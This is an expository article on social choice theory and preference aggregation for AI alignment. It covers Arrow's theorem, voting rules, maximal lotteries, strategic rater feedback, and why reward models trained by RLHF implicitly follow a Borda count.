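# Social choice theory and whether human preferences can be aggregated for AI

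## Collective preferences and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine several people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. Economists and philosophers developed it with elections and public policy in mind, where the options are candidates, budgets or tax laws. It now also applies to artificial intelligence, because a chatbot serves many people who disagree about how it should behave, and the company that trains it still has to settle on one policy. That policy combines some people's preferences through some procedure, even if nobody chose the procedure deliberately.

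Companies already aggregate preferences when they train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic method, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each possible answer a number meant to reflect how much people like it, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The method assumes that there is one true reward function and that people's choices reflect it, with some noise. If half the raters want one thing and half want another, that assumption is false, but the fitted model still combines their preferences somehow. The paper calls the result an opaque or flawed form of preference aggregation.

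A reward model scores each answer with a single number, so it always ranks the answers, even when the raters as a group have no ranking.

### Majority cycles

A group can lack a ranking even when every member has one. The Marquis de Condorcet showed how in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with his example. One person ranks three options ABC (A first, C last), another ranks them BCA, and a third ranks them CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Because of this majority cycle, whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

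Conitzer and colleagues give a larger example with 23 voters. To make it concrete, suppose the voters are ranking policies for a chatbot that faces a contested political question. Under A it declines to take a side, under B it sets out the main positions at length, and under C it gives the view that most experts hold. The full list of everyone's rankings is the preference profile:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
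|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

In pairwise votes, A beats B by 12 to 11, with the support of the ABC, ACB and CAB voters (4 + 4 + 4). B beats C by 13 to 10, with the ABC and BCA voters (4 + 9). C beats A by 15 to 8, with the BCA, CAB and CBA voters (9 + 4 + 2). So the majority preferences form a cycle here too.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns any preference profile into a collective ranking or choice. Many rules produce a ranking from this profile. One is the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. A has 8 first places and 4 second places, for 20 points. B has 9 and 6, for 24, and C has 6 and 13, for 25. The Borda ranking is therefore C, B, A.

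Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to that voter's next choice. C has 6 first places, against 8 for A and 9 for B, so C is eliminated and ranks last. Four of its ballots move to A and two to B, so A beats B by 12 to 11 and the ranking is A, B, C.

Ranked pairs goes through the majority results from the widest margin to the narrowest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. It accepts C over A, which has a margin of 7, and then B over C, which has a margin of 3. It rejects A over B, which has a margin of 1, because that would complete a cycle. The resulting ranking is B, C, A.

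These three well-known rules produce three different winners from the same profile. C does well under Borda because few people rank it last, but badly under instant runoff because few people rank it first. The profile doesn't determine which of these facts should count for more, so Stanford's *Aggregation*, a course text on learning from human preferences, treats the choice of rule as a value judgment.

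### What Arrow proved

Condorcet, Borda and their successors studied particular procedures in search of a better rule that everybody could agree on. Around 1950, Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, instead wrote down properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have them.

His theorem runs as follows. Suppose there are at least three options and finitely many people. Suppose that an aggregation rule gives a collective ranking for every possible preference profile, and that this ranking is always complete (it compares any two options, perhaps as tied) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). Suppose also that the rule meets two conditions:

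- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B.

Then the rule has a dictator, a person whose strict preference between any two options becomes the collective preference, whatever everyone else wants.

There is a case for each assumption. Arrow required the rule to handle every profile because people normally choose a rule before they know what anyone's preferences will be. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 profiles. Sometimes people know enough to exclude a few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of selfish people dividing a pie, where everyone prefers a larger slice for themselves. It is harder to see what a company could exclude in advance about the opinions of everyone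 who might use a chatbot.

The demand for a transitive ranking is more open to dispute. Arrow first defended it as a requirement of rational choice, and James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a group isn't a person and needn't be rational in the way a person is. Arrow later argued that the outcome shouldn't depend on the route taken to it. The 23 voters illustrate his concern, because whoever sets the order of their votes picks the result. If they vote on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B against C, A wins, and if they start with C against A, B wins.

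Unanimity looks hardest to deny. Arrow thought that only a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want" could reject it. (Amartya Sen later showed that it can clash with giving each person the final say over their own private affairs, so it isn't entirely innocent.)

The ban on dictators needs little defence either, although "dictator" is a technical term for Arrow and a dictator in his sense need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three on which one member always copies whoever is sitting closest. He counts as a dictator because he is on the winning side of every majority vote. But the example depends on restricting which profiles are possible. If every profile is possible, a dictator gets his way even when everyone else wants the opposite.

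The remaining condition, IIA, is the least obvious. Mapping Ignorance's *Voting theory* (2021) gives a practical reason for it. Without IIA, a person who controls the agenda could change the result between A and B just by adding or removing an option C. This is a concern in RLHF, where the options are often whichever answers the engineers happened to sample. Arrow also argued that society can't observe people's preferences about unavailable options, and so shouldn't rely on them.

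The argument from observation supports only part of IIA. Gerry Mackie used the 2000 US presidential election as an example. It seems right that the collective ranking of Bush and Gore shouldn't depend on what voters think of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. But IIA also forbids using their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whose support was as easy to observe as anyone else's. This objection doesn't defeat the agenda argument. Still, the case for IIA is weaker than the case for unanimity, and people who want a workable rule relax it more often than any other condition.

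### How the Borda count breaks IIA

If the 23 voters choose only between B and C, B wins by 13 to 10 under Borda or any other sensible rule. When A is also an option, Borda ranks C first with 25 points to B's 24, even though no voter has changed their mind about B and C.

IIA compares two profiles over the same options, which is slightly different from deleting an option. Arrow seems to have confused the two when he illustrated the condition with a candidate who dies after the polls close. But a case that fits the exact wording is easy to build. If all three options remain and the four CAB voters move A to last place, so that they vote CBA, every voter still ranks B against C as before. B gains four points and now leads C by 28 to 25, so the collective ranking of B and C has flipped because four people changed their opinion of A.

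The other two rules fail as well. Instant runoff ranks A above C, though C beats A by 15 to 8 when B is removed. Ranked pairs puts B above A, though A beats B by 12 to 11 when C is removed. Any ranking without ties must contradict at least one of the three majorities in a cycle, so any rule that follows the majority when there are only two options will fail for at least one pair in this profile.

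### Why the theorem is true

The proof of Arrow's theorem is short. *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (Starr, 2010) gives a version that follows Sen's. Its central idea is the decisive group. A group is decisive for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. The proof starts with a decisive group that contains everyone and narrows it to one person.

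The preliminary step is to show that a group with power over one pair of alternatives has power over every pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A to B and everyone outside it prefers B to A. Now let the members rank A above B and B above C, while the outsiders rank B above both A and C and order A and C however they like. The collective ranking has A above B by assumption and B above C by unanimity, so it has A above C by transitivity. The outsiders' views on A and C could have been anything, and IIA makes all other preferences irrelevant to that pair, so the group is decisive for A over C. Repeating the argument with the letters changed shows that the group is decisive for every pair. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) call their version of this step the contagion lemma.

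The next step is to shrink the decisive group. We split a decisive group of at least two members into two parts, Left and Right. Suppose everyone in Left ranks ABC, everyone in Right ranks BCA, and everyone outside the group ranks CAB. This is Condorcet's cycle again, with blocs of people in place of single voters. Both Left and Right prefer B to C, so the collective ranking must put B above C. The remaining question is where it puts A.

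If A ranks above C, then Left has prevailed over everyone else, because only Left prefers A to C. By the contagion argument, Left is decisive for every pair. If A does not rank above C, then B is above C and C is at least level with A, so B is above A. Only Right prefers B to A, so by the same argument Right is decisive for every pair. Therefore either Left or Right must be decisive on its own.

Unanimity makes the group of all 23 voters decisive. We can split this group, keep a decisive part, and repeat. After at most 22 rounds, the decisive group has one member, who is a dictator. The theorem requires a finite number of people for this step, because with infinitely many the splitting might never get down to one person.

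*From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) works through a small case that readers can check by hand, in which three people strictly rank three options. There are more than 10^168 possible rules for turning their profiles into collective rankings, but unanimity and IIA cut the candidates down to eight. Three are dictatorships, one for each person, and a fourth is majority rule. The other four follow any unanimous preference, but otherwise one sides with the minority and the remaining three each contradict a particular person. Majority rule and minority rule both produce cycles on Condorcet's profile. The contrary rules also produce cycles. Suppose the rule contradicts the first voter, who ranks CBA, while the others rank BCA and CAB. It then puts A above B and B above C, but all three voters prefer C to A, so unanimity puts C above A and completes a cycle. Only the three dictatorships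 produce a consistent ranking for every profile.

### What does not follow

As D'Antoni's version of Arrow's theorem makes plain, each non-dictatorial rule that respects unanimity and IIA fails to give a ranking on at least one profile. The same rule may work well on other profiles, so the theorem does not prove that collective preferences are always incoherent, as people sometimes think. If two people rank ABC and a third ranks CBA, majority voting gives ABC without a cycle. The cycle among the 23 voters would disappear if just one of the ABC voters switched to BAC. B would then beat A by 12 to 11, the other two majorities would stay the same, and majority voting would give the ranking BCA. How often real profiles cycle is an empirical question, and the theorem has no bearing on it.

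Arrow's theorem doesn't make all voting rules equally bad. Every non-dictatorial rule violates at least one of Arrow's conditions, but rules differ considerably in which ones they violate and when. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* work through a stylised American presidential election with 100,000 voters in which Gore beats each of Bush, Nader and Buchanan head to head. Although there is no cycle, Borda elects Bush, because he ranks higher on the ballots overall, whereas ranked pairs elects Gore. Under runoff rules, an option can even lose because voters ranked it higher. In another of the notes' examples, a winning option loses after two voters move it up their ballots.

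Counting how many of Arrow's conditions each rule satisfies is not much help in choosing between rules, because a dictatorship satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship.

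## What has to be given up to get a collective ranking

A group that wants a collective ranking without a dictator has to drop or weaken one of Arrow's other assumptions. Unanimity is a poor choice because relaxing the others leaves more possibilities. Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that, if either option in any pair can come out ahead, the conditions that remain without unanimity allow only a dictator or a reverse dictator, whose preferences the collective ranking always reverses.

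### Weakening IIA

Without IIA, a group can use any of the familiar voting rules. They rank every profile, respect unanimity and have no dictator. But Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs picked three different winners for the 23 voters, so the group still needs a reason to prefer one rule. The result also depends on which options are on the list.

That is a problem for AI, because a model can word the same answer in endless ways. Suppose somebody adds a paraphrase of B, called B′, and every voter ranks it directly below B. B gains a point on all 23 ballots, while C gains one only from the 10 voters who prefer C to B. C's Borda score rises from 25 to 35 and B's from 24 to 47, so B now wins. RLHF has the same problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard reward model with unlimited data and complete freedom to score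 each answer would rank the answers exactly as the Borda count does. Engineers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

Maskin (2024) nevertheless defends Borda in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, arguing that IIA is stricter than it needs to be for its main purpose, which is to keep out spoilers. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump, Trump has the most first places because Rubio takes some that would otherwise go to Kasich. IIA prevents this, but it also forbids using a third option to judge how strongly voters prefer one option to another. If a voter ranks C between A and B, their preference between A and B is probably stronger than if they rank C above or below both. Maskin proves that this holds on average, provided that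 an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the options.

His modified condition therefore also lets the collective ranking of A and B depend on how many options each person places between them. It permits Borda's earlier reversal of B and C, because the four voters who caused it had moved A out from between the two, which weakened the evidence that they felt strongly about that choice. Plurality voting and runoffs still fail the modified condition, because spoilers affect them.

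Maskin then proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that handles every profile, meets the modified condition, treats voters equally and options equally, responds when an option gains support, and is consistent across groups. Consistency means that if separate groups arrive at the same strict ranking, its top option also comes top when they vote together. Nearly every rule in use meets the other requirements, so the modified IIA rules out most of the alternatives. The proof assumes a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite electorates with an additional axiom.

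The paraphrase, B′, shows where the inference about strength of preference goes wrong. Everyone who prefers B to C ranks B′ between them, and the modified condition allows this to count as a sign of strong preference. But B′ only rewords B, so its position is no evidence of how strongly anyone prefers B to C. Maskin would presumably reply that society often chooses a rule before it knows what the options will be, and so has to treat them as interchangeable. This is reasonable for elections, but less convincing for engineers who know beforehand that many of the options will be near-copies.

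The Borda count also compares the strength of different voters' preferences, although no axiom includes such a comparison. Maskin points out that one voter who ranks A two places above B cancels two voters who rank B one place above A.

### Adding strength of preference

If the strength of preferences matters, a rule could use it directly instead of inferring it from rankings. Arrow rejected this approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his view that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. He thought that even if we could measure how strongly each person felt, we would have no way to say how much one person's preference should count against another's.

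John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is the best-known argument for adding utilities anyway. Its first premise is that each person has preferences over gambles as well as certain outcomes, and that these meet the usual axioms of rational choice under risk. A utility function can then represent them, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Harsanyi also assumes that the collective preferences meet the same axioms, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the collective is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that collective utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

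W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If the collective also sides with anybody who has a preference when nobody else objects, all the weights can be positive.

The theorem does not supply the weights, and they can determine which option wins. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B by 1 unit each, and 10 people prefer B to A by 10 units each. With equal weights, B wins by 100 to 60. If we halve the ten people's scale, so that each prefers B by 5 units, A wins by 60 to 50. But a person whose utilities all halve still makes the same choices, even among gambles, so we cannot learn which scale is right by observing the ten. Choosing a scale requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment of how strong one person's preference is relative to another's.

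Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the intensity of people's preferences doesn't help if intensities can't be compared between people. Suppose a rule receives everyone's utilities, but its result must stay the same when the zero or unit of any one person's scale changes. Suppose also that the ranking of A and B depends only on people's utilities for A and B, as IIA requires. Changing the zero and unit of a person's scale can turn their two utilities into any other two numbers in the same order. So only the order can affect the result, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

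Giving everyone a scale from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best still compares preferences between people, and the comparison isn't obviously fair, since some people care more than others. If A and B are the only options, the scale makes all 70 preferences equally strong, so A wins by 60 to 10, as it would under majority rule. Adding a terrible option can shrink the gap between A and B on a person's scale, so the result again depends on which other options are listed.

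Maskin has two further objections. A utility function built from gambles measures willingness to take risks, not strength of feeling, and willingness to take risks seems irrelevant when the options involve no risk. And if strength counts, people have a reason to exaggerate it, even when there are only two options. The ten people who want B would do better to report 10 units than 5. Neither objection shows that comparisons between people are meaningless, since we make them whenever we give the last seat to the person who looks most tired. But the objections make it hard to see how a company could collect comparable utilities from millions of strangers.

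The premise that everyone assigns the same probabilities also matters. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets utility 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Before they see the cake, both would rather have it all go to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green than split it equally. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, compared with 20 from an equal split.

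A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum once it has seen the cake can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and sharing it scores 20. Alice gets the whole cake only if r is at least 2/3, and Bob only if r is at most 1/3, so no fixed r allows both. Critch and Russell prove that if an arrangement can't be improved for one person without making another worse off, its weights must shift over time towards whoever predicted the robot's observations better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake shifts them to nine to one in Alice's favour.

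Whether we should want this is unclear. Whatever the colour, the bet yields a total utility of 30, while sharing yields 40. The bet looks good to both only because they disagree about a fact, and at least one of them is badly mistaken. An AI system that followed the theorem for long enough could end up ignoring people because their forecasts were poor, though their interests were as real as anyone else's.

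### Leaving some pairs unranked

Arrow required the collective ranking to compare every pair of options. Without that requirement, a group could rank A above B only when everyone prefers A, and otherwise leave the pair unranked. The result is always transitive, satisfies unanimity and IIA, and has no dictator, but it is nearly useless when people disagree. Among the 23 voters, at least eight dissent on every pair, so the rule ranks nothing.

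The proof of Arrow's theorem fails here because it relies on C being ranked at least as high as A whenever A isn't ranked above C. If the rule can leave A and C unranked relative to each other, we can split a decisive group into two parts without either being decisive.

Relaxing the requirement that the collective ranking be transitive or complete doesn't allow much more than the unanimity rule. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if only strict collective preferences must be transitive, so that A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C, Arrow's other conditions produce an oligarchy. An oligarchy is a group that gets its way whenever its members agree. Each member also has a veto, so if one of them prefers A to B, the collective can't rank B above A. John Weymark proved a similar result in 1984 for rankings that are transitive but incomplete. The oligarchy may be a single dictator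 or include everybody. If the rule treats people equally, it has to include everybody, so any one person can prevent the collective from ranking A above B by preferring B.

Ranking A above B only if a large share of voters agrees seems like a sensible compromise. The share needed to prevent a cycle depends on the number of options in it. In a cycle of m options, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on until the last beats the first. A voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most m − 1 of these m comparisons, because agreeing with all of them would be a cyclic preference. Average support across the comparisons is therefore at most (m − 1)/m, and at least one comparison has no more support than that. If the rule requires more than (m − 1)/m, a cycle of m options is impossible.

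A lower requirement can still allow a cycle. Suppose m options are arranged in a circle and voters are split equally among m rankings, each starting at a different option and going round the circle, as Condorcet's three voters were. Each option then beats the next with exactly (m − 1)/m of the vote. Ruling out cycles therefore takes a majority of more than two thirds with three options, more than 90% with ten, and more than 99% with a hundred. For a chatbot that could give thousands of answers to a question, that is practically unanimity. Even the three-option requirement would settle none of the comparisons for the 23 voters, whose largest majority is 15, or 65%.

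The resulting preferences also needn't be transitive. If four people rank ABC, three rank CAB and three rank BCA, seven of the ten prefer A to B and seven prefer B to C. Both majorities exceed two thirds, so the rule puts A above B and B above C. It doesn't rank A against C, because only six of the ten prefer C to A.

### Choosing by lottery

A group can also give up on a definite winner and choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the votes. A maximal lottery is a random choice that no option or other lottery beats by majority on average. Among the 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. Suppose the lottery picks A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Replacing it with A for certain would gain 1 vote whenever it would have picked B and lose 7 whenever it would have picked C, which breaks even on average if b = 7c. Replacing it with B breaks even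 if a = 3c, and these two equations also make replacing it with C break even, since they give 7a = 3b. The probabilities are therefore 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several attractive properties of the method. A maximal lottery exists for every profile, and computers can find one quickly. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. Copies of an option split its probability and leave the other options' probabilities unchanged, so the trick with B′ no longer works. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that alignment methods should imitate rules of this kind. Chance is easier to accept for a chatbot than for a presidency, because the chatbot can draw again in every conversation. Still, two people who ask the same question may get different treatment purely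 by luck, and the method doesn't produce a collective ranking of the options.

The probabilities can also jump. If one of the ABC voters switches to BAC, B beats both rivals and its probability goes from 7/11 to 1. Khalaf and colleagues found a related problem in data from LMArena, a public website where people compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. With all the votes pooled, the lottery gave all the probability to one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse with speakers of some languages. When the researchers instead maximised the result for the worst-served language group, the lottery divided the probability among four models. So a lottery doesn't automatically protect minorities, because if a majority prefers one option to each of the others, everybody gets that option.

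### Ruling out some profiles

The remaining assumption is that the rule must handle every profile. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works well if preferences are single-peaked. This means the options lie along a line, such as left to right in politics, and each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it on either side.

If we arrange an odd number of voters from left to right by their favourite options, the middle voter's favourite beats any option to its left, because she and everyone on her right prefer it and together they are a majority. It beats any option to its right for the same reason. Removing the middle voter's favourite and repeating the argument with the remaining options gives a complete ranking without cycles.

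The 23 voters' preferences aren't single-peaked. The natural order for the three chatbot policies is declining to take a side (A), setting out the main positions (B), then giving the experts' view (C). A voter with single-peaked preferences in that order would never rank B last, but eight voters do. Reordering the policies doesn't help, because whichever one is in the middle is some voter's last choice.

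Single-peaked preferences, where they exist, allow the escape from Arrow's theorem that gives up the least, since majority voting then needs no lotteries, vetoes or measurements of utility. But a company can't just assume that its users have such preferences, because people judge answers by accuracy, tone, length and politics at once, and a single line may not capture that. How much this matters depends on how often real preferences produce cycles.

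### How common majority cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that for AI the answer is almost always. They count a reward model as capturing a group's preferences if it scores one answer above another whenever a majority prefers it. Assuming no exact ties, they prove that such a reward model exists if and only if there is no majority cycle. A cycle would require A to score above B, B above C and C above A. Without a cycle, the majorities form a ranking, and any scores that fall as we go down it will do. (Training may not find those scores. A reward model that follows Borda can contradict the majority even without a cycle, just as Borda elected Bush over Gore in the earlier example.)

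With three answers, only about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six strict rankings lead to a cycle. But Liu and colleagues also prove that if each rater's ranking is an independent random draw, with every ranking equally likely, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. For example, three raters can rank three answers in 216 ways, and 12 of these, or one in 18, produce a cycle. A hundred answers contain 33 trios with no answers in common, each with an independent one-in-18 chance of a cycle, so the probability of a cycle somewhere is at least 84%. With 300 answers it is over 99%. The chance that one answer beats all the others falls towards zero much more slowly than the chance of avoiding a cycle.

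Nobody ranks answers like this, since most people prefer a correct, readable answer to gibberish. The paper therefore also considers a model in which better answers have larger weights, and each rater fills a ranking from the top by drawing from the remaining answers in proportion to their weights. If the weights stay within fixed bounds and the number of raters is fixed, cycles still become nearly certain as the number of answers grows, but the speed now depends on how many raters there are. If the list of answers is fixed instead, and the answers all have different weights, cycles disappear as the number of raters grows. This is because all raters draw from the same weights, so a majority of a large enough group will almost certainly prefer the better answer in every pair.

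Real elections rarely produce a cycle among the top candidates. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for a candidate who beat every other head to head, and found one in all but 2 of 538 American elections, all but 14 of 1,070 Scottish ones, and all of 328 Australian ones. One exception was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, where Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. But about 26% of 22,309 online polls had no option that beat every other. These polls typically had far fewer voters than public elections and often more options, and the random models predict that a head-to-head winner is less likely under those conditions.

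Some of those failures may be ties, which are common in small groups. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 14% of the elections had no option that beat every other, but in more than half of these, at least one option lost to no rival. Rankings of cities were the most extreme case, with only 37% having a city that beat every other and another 28% having one that tied at least one rival but lost to none. In the remaining third or so, every city lost to some other city. Cities, like chatbot answers, can be good or bad in many different ways, so these rankings may be a better guide to how people rank chatbot answers than a mayoral election is.

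The data from AI feedback look more like the public elections. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines human votes on AI models for four tasks, and in each task one model beats all the others. Majority preferences are fully transitive for text and search, but not for image generation or questions about images. The image-generation data include a cycle of three models whose majorities are only 51% or 52%, so a few more votes might remove it. However, these votes compare whole models across many prompts, while the theorems of Liu and colleagues concern individual answers to one prompt. A cycle in people's preferences among answers to a question about abortion could easily disappear in an average that also includes prompts about recipes and spreadsheets.

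## The 2024 proposal to combine human feedback by explicit voting rules

Even when a majority ranking exists, a developer has to decide whether to follow it. Conitzer and eleven colleagues argue that developers should make such decisions openly, using voting rules with known properties, instead of leaving them to the details of a training method. Their position paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They expect explicit voting to be fairer, easier for the public to accept, and better at answering factual questions, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

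Before holding a vote, a developer has to decide what the options are. They could be every possible setting of a model's parameters, but nobody could rank those. Companies usually ask raters about a few sampled answers to one prompt, which is easier but leaves open how the result should apply to other prompts. The options could also be probability distributions over answers, so that a chatbot doesn't leave out the same considerations every time it answers a controversial question.

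Ideally, everyone whom the system affects would have a vote. Since that is impractical, the paper suggests representative samples like those used for citizens' assemblies, elected representatives, or letting people delegate their votes. In practice, developers have often recruited raters through online marketplaces for paid tasks, such as Mechanical Turk. (Seth Baum had argued in 2020 that designers must decide who counts before any vote can take place.)

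Feedback should take a form that is natural to give, informative about people's values, and usable in training. Sorting answers alphabetically would be easy and produce usable data, but it wouldn't reveal anybody's values. Written comments are informative but were hard to train on directly in 2024. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose the format and having a language model convert their remarks into rankings or ratings.

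### Two ways to add a vote

In a simple version of RLHF, one rater ranks several answers to a prompt, and this ranking becomes training data for the reward model. In the paper's first design, each member of a jury ranks the answers, a voting rule combines the rankings, and only the collective ranking goes to the reward model. The rest of the training stays the same. The developer would have to choose the voting rule and could be asked to defend it.

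In a variant of this design, engineers train a model to predict how a person with certain characteristics would rate an answer. They generate a large set of imaginary raters whose characteristics match those of the affected population, and combine the predicted ratings into a single score, for example by averaging them. Training then rewards answers with high scores. This can correct for a pool of raters in which some groups are overrepresented. But averaging assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and because nobody asks the people being represented, the predictions may be little more than stereotypes of them.

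The second design uses the same predicted ratings to simulate a collective decision. A voting rule picks a winner from the candidate answers, and the chatbot learns to imitate the winners. The rule could also pick three answers for the chatbot to present together. Alternatively, the system could hold the vote live by writing many candidate answers to each prompt, simulating everyone's ratings and returning the winner. This design needs only a collective choice, not a collective ranking, but a theorem similar to Arrow's applies to rules that choose a winner.

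### Strategic feedback

Some people will exaggerate once they know their feedback shapes a model. Suppose three people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the developer takes the average, the answer gets 5. By reporting 0, the first person can pull the average down to 4, which is closer to her honest rating. If the developer takes the median instead, the answer gets 6 whether she reports 3 or 0, so she gains nothing by lying.

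The median can't solve the problem in general, because of a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. Suppose a rule picks one winner from every preference profile without using chance, and at least three options can win. Then either the rule is a dictatorship or, in some profile, a voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to the median in the example because each person there has single-peaked preferences, wanting only that the final rating be as close as possible to her own.

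Training, though, uses ratings to choose between answers, and raters can then manipulate the median as well. Suppose Ann gives X a 6 and Y a 7, a second person gives X a 4 and Y a 5, and a third gives X an 8 and Y a 5. The medians are 6 for X and 5 for Y, so X wins, although Ann prefers Y. If she reports 0 for X, its median falls to 4 and Y wins.

Pairwise comparisons give raters less opportunity to exaggerate. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) consider people whose utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They prove that RLHF gives each of these people the same expected benefit as a lottery that picks a random rater for each query and follows that rater's choice. Nobody can gain by lying in the lottery, because a rater's report affects the answer only when she is picked. Lying doesn't help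 under RLHF either, if raters choose without random error.

The result doesn't contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite, since the outcome depends on chance. But it assumes that the model receives the same mix of queries in use as in training, and that it chooses between answers with the probabilities it learned from raters. The result doesn't apply to a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer.

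### Unstable preferences and separate systems

Conitzer and colleagues have doubts about parts of their own programme. Training methods usually assume that people have stable preferences and report them with some random error. But they cite a study of kidney allocation in which people could become indecisive when their answers had moral implications. A developer could try to correct for such effects, but would need a theory of people's "true" values, and the authors ask whether such values exist. The correction might also discard valuable information or give developers a pretext for removing inconvenient feedback.

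They also ask whether everyone needs to share one system, though they would prefer to avoid competing systems if possible. Just as people who can't agree on a restaurant can split up, each country or group of like-minded people could have its own AI. For chatbots, this would avoid much of the aggregation problem. It works less well for a government that needs a single system for all its citizens, and several AIs with different goals might come into conflict.

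### Why reward models follow Borda

The paper's claim that training already aggregates preferences by an unstated rule has held up well. In their survey of later work, Halpern and colleagues explain why standard reward learning amounts to a Borda count.

Let r(y) be the score that a reward model gives to answer y. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, predicts that a rater will prefer y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Engineers choose the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. If they have unlimited data and can give every answer whatever score they like, the best scores satisfy this condition for each y:

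average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = share of its comparisons that y wins

So the model has to predict each answer's overall win rate correctly, though it can be wrong about particular pairs. The left side of the equation increases with r(y), so answers with higher win rates get higher scores. If engineers draw the comparison pairs evenly, an answer's win rate is its Borda count on a different scale.

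If each of the 23 voters compares every pair, C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20. The resulting scores are about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. The model therefore predicts that 51% of voters prefer C to B, but only 43% do.

The gap between the scores of C and B is small, but later training can magnify it. The standard formula multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(kr), where r is the answer's score and k sets how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the three answers start out equally likely and k is 50, C ends up with about 95% of the probability.

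Many developers clean the data by recording only which answer most raters preferred and discarding the margin. Engineers may think of this as removing noise, but it also changes the voting rule. The reward model then ranks answers by how many other answers each one beats, which is known as Copeland's rule. For the 23 voters, this gives a three-way tie.

Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that divide people, which is often what a developer wants, although critics complain that it rewards blandness. But its sensitivity to paraphrases is a serious problem here, because language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Adding the paraphrase B′ would put B ahead of C even if the 23 voters were evenly split between the two wordings, since B and B′ would each get 35.5 points and C would get 35.

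Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who give each answer less weight if it has close neighbours. The two versions of B would each count for about half, so C would rank first again. The method requires someone to choose a measure of how similar two answers are. Near-copies can also affect maximal lotteries, even though exact copies do not.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

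In the Borda result, each answer can have its own score, but a real reward model also has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it computes scores from features of the answers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of features can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the other.

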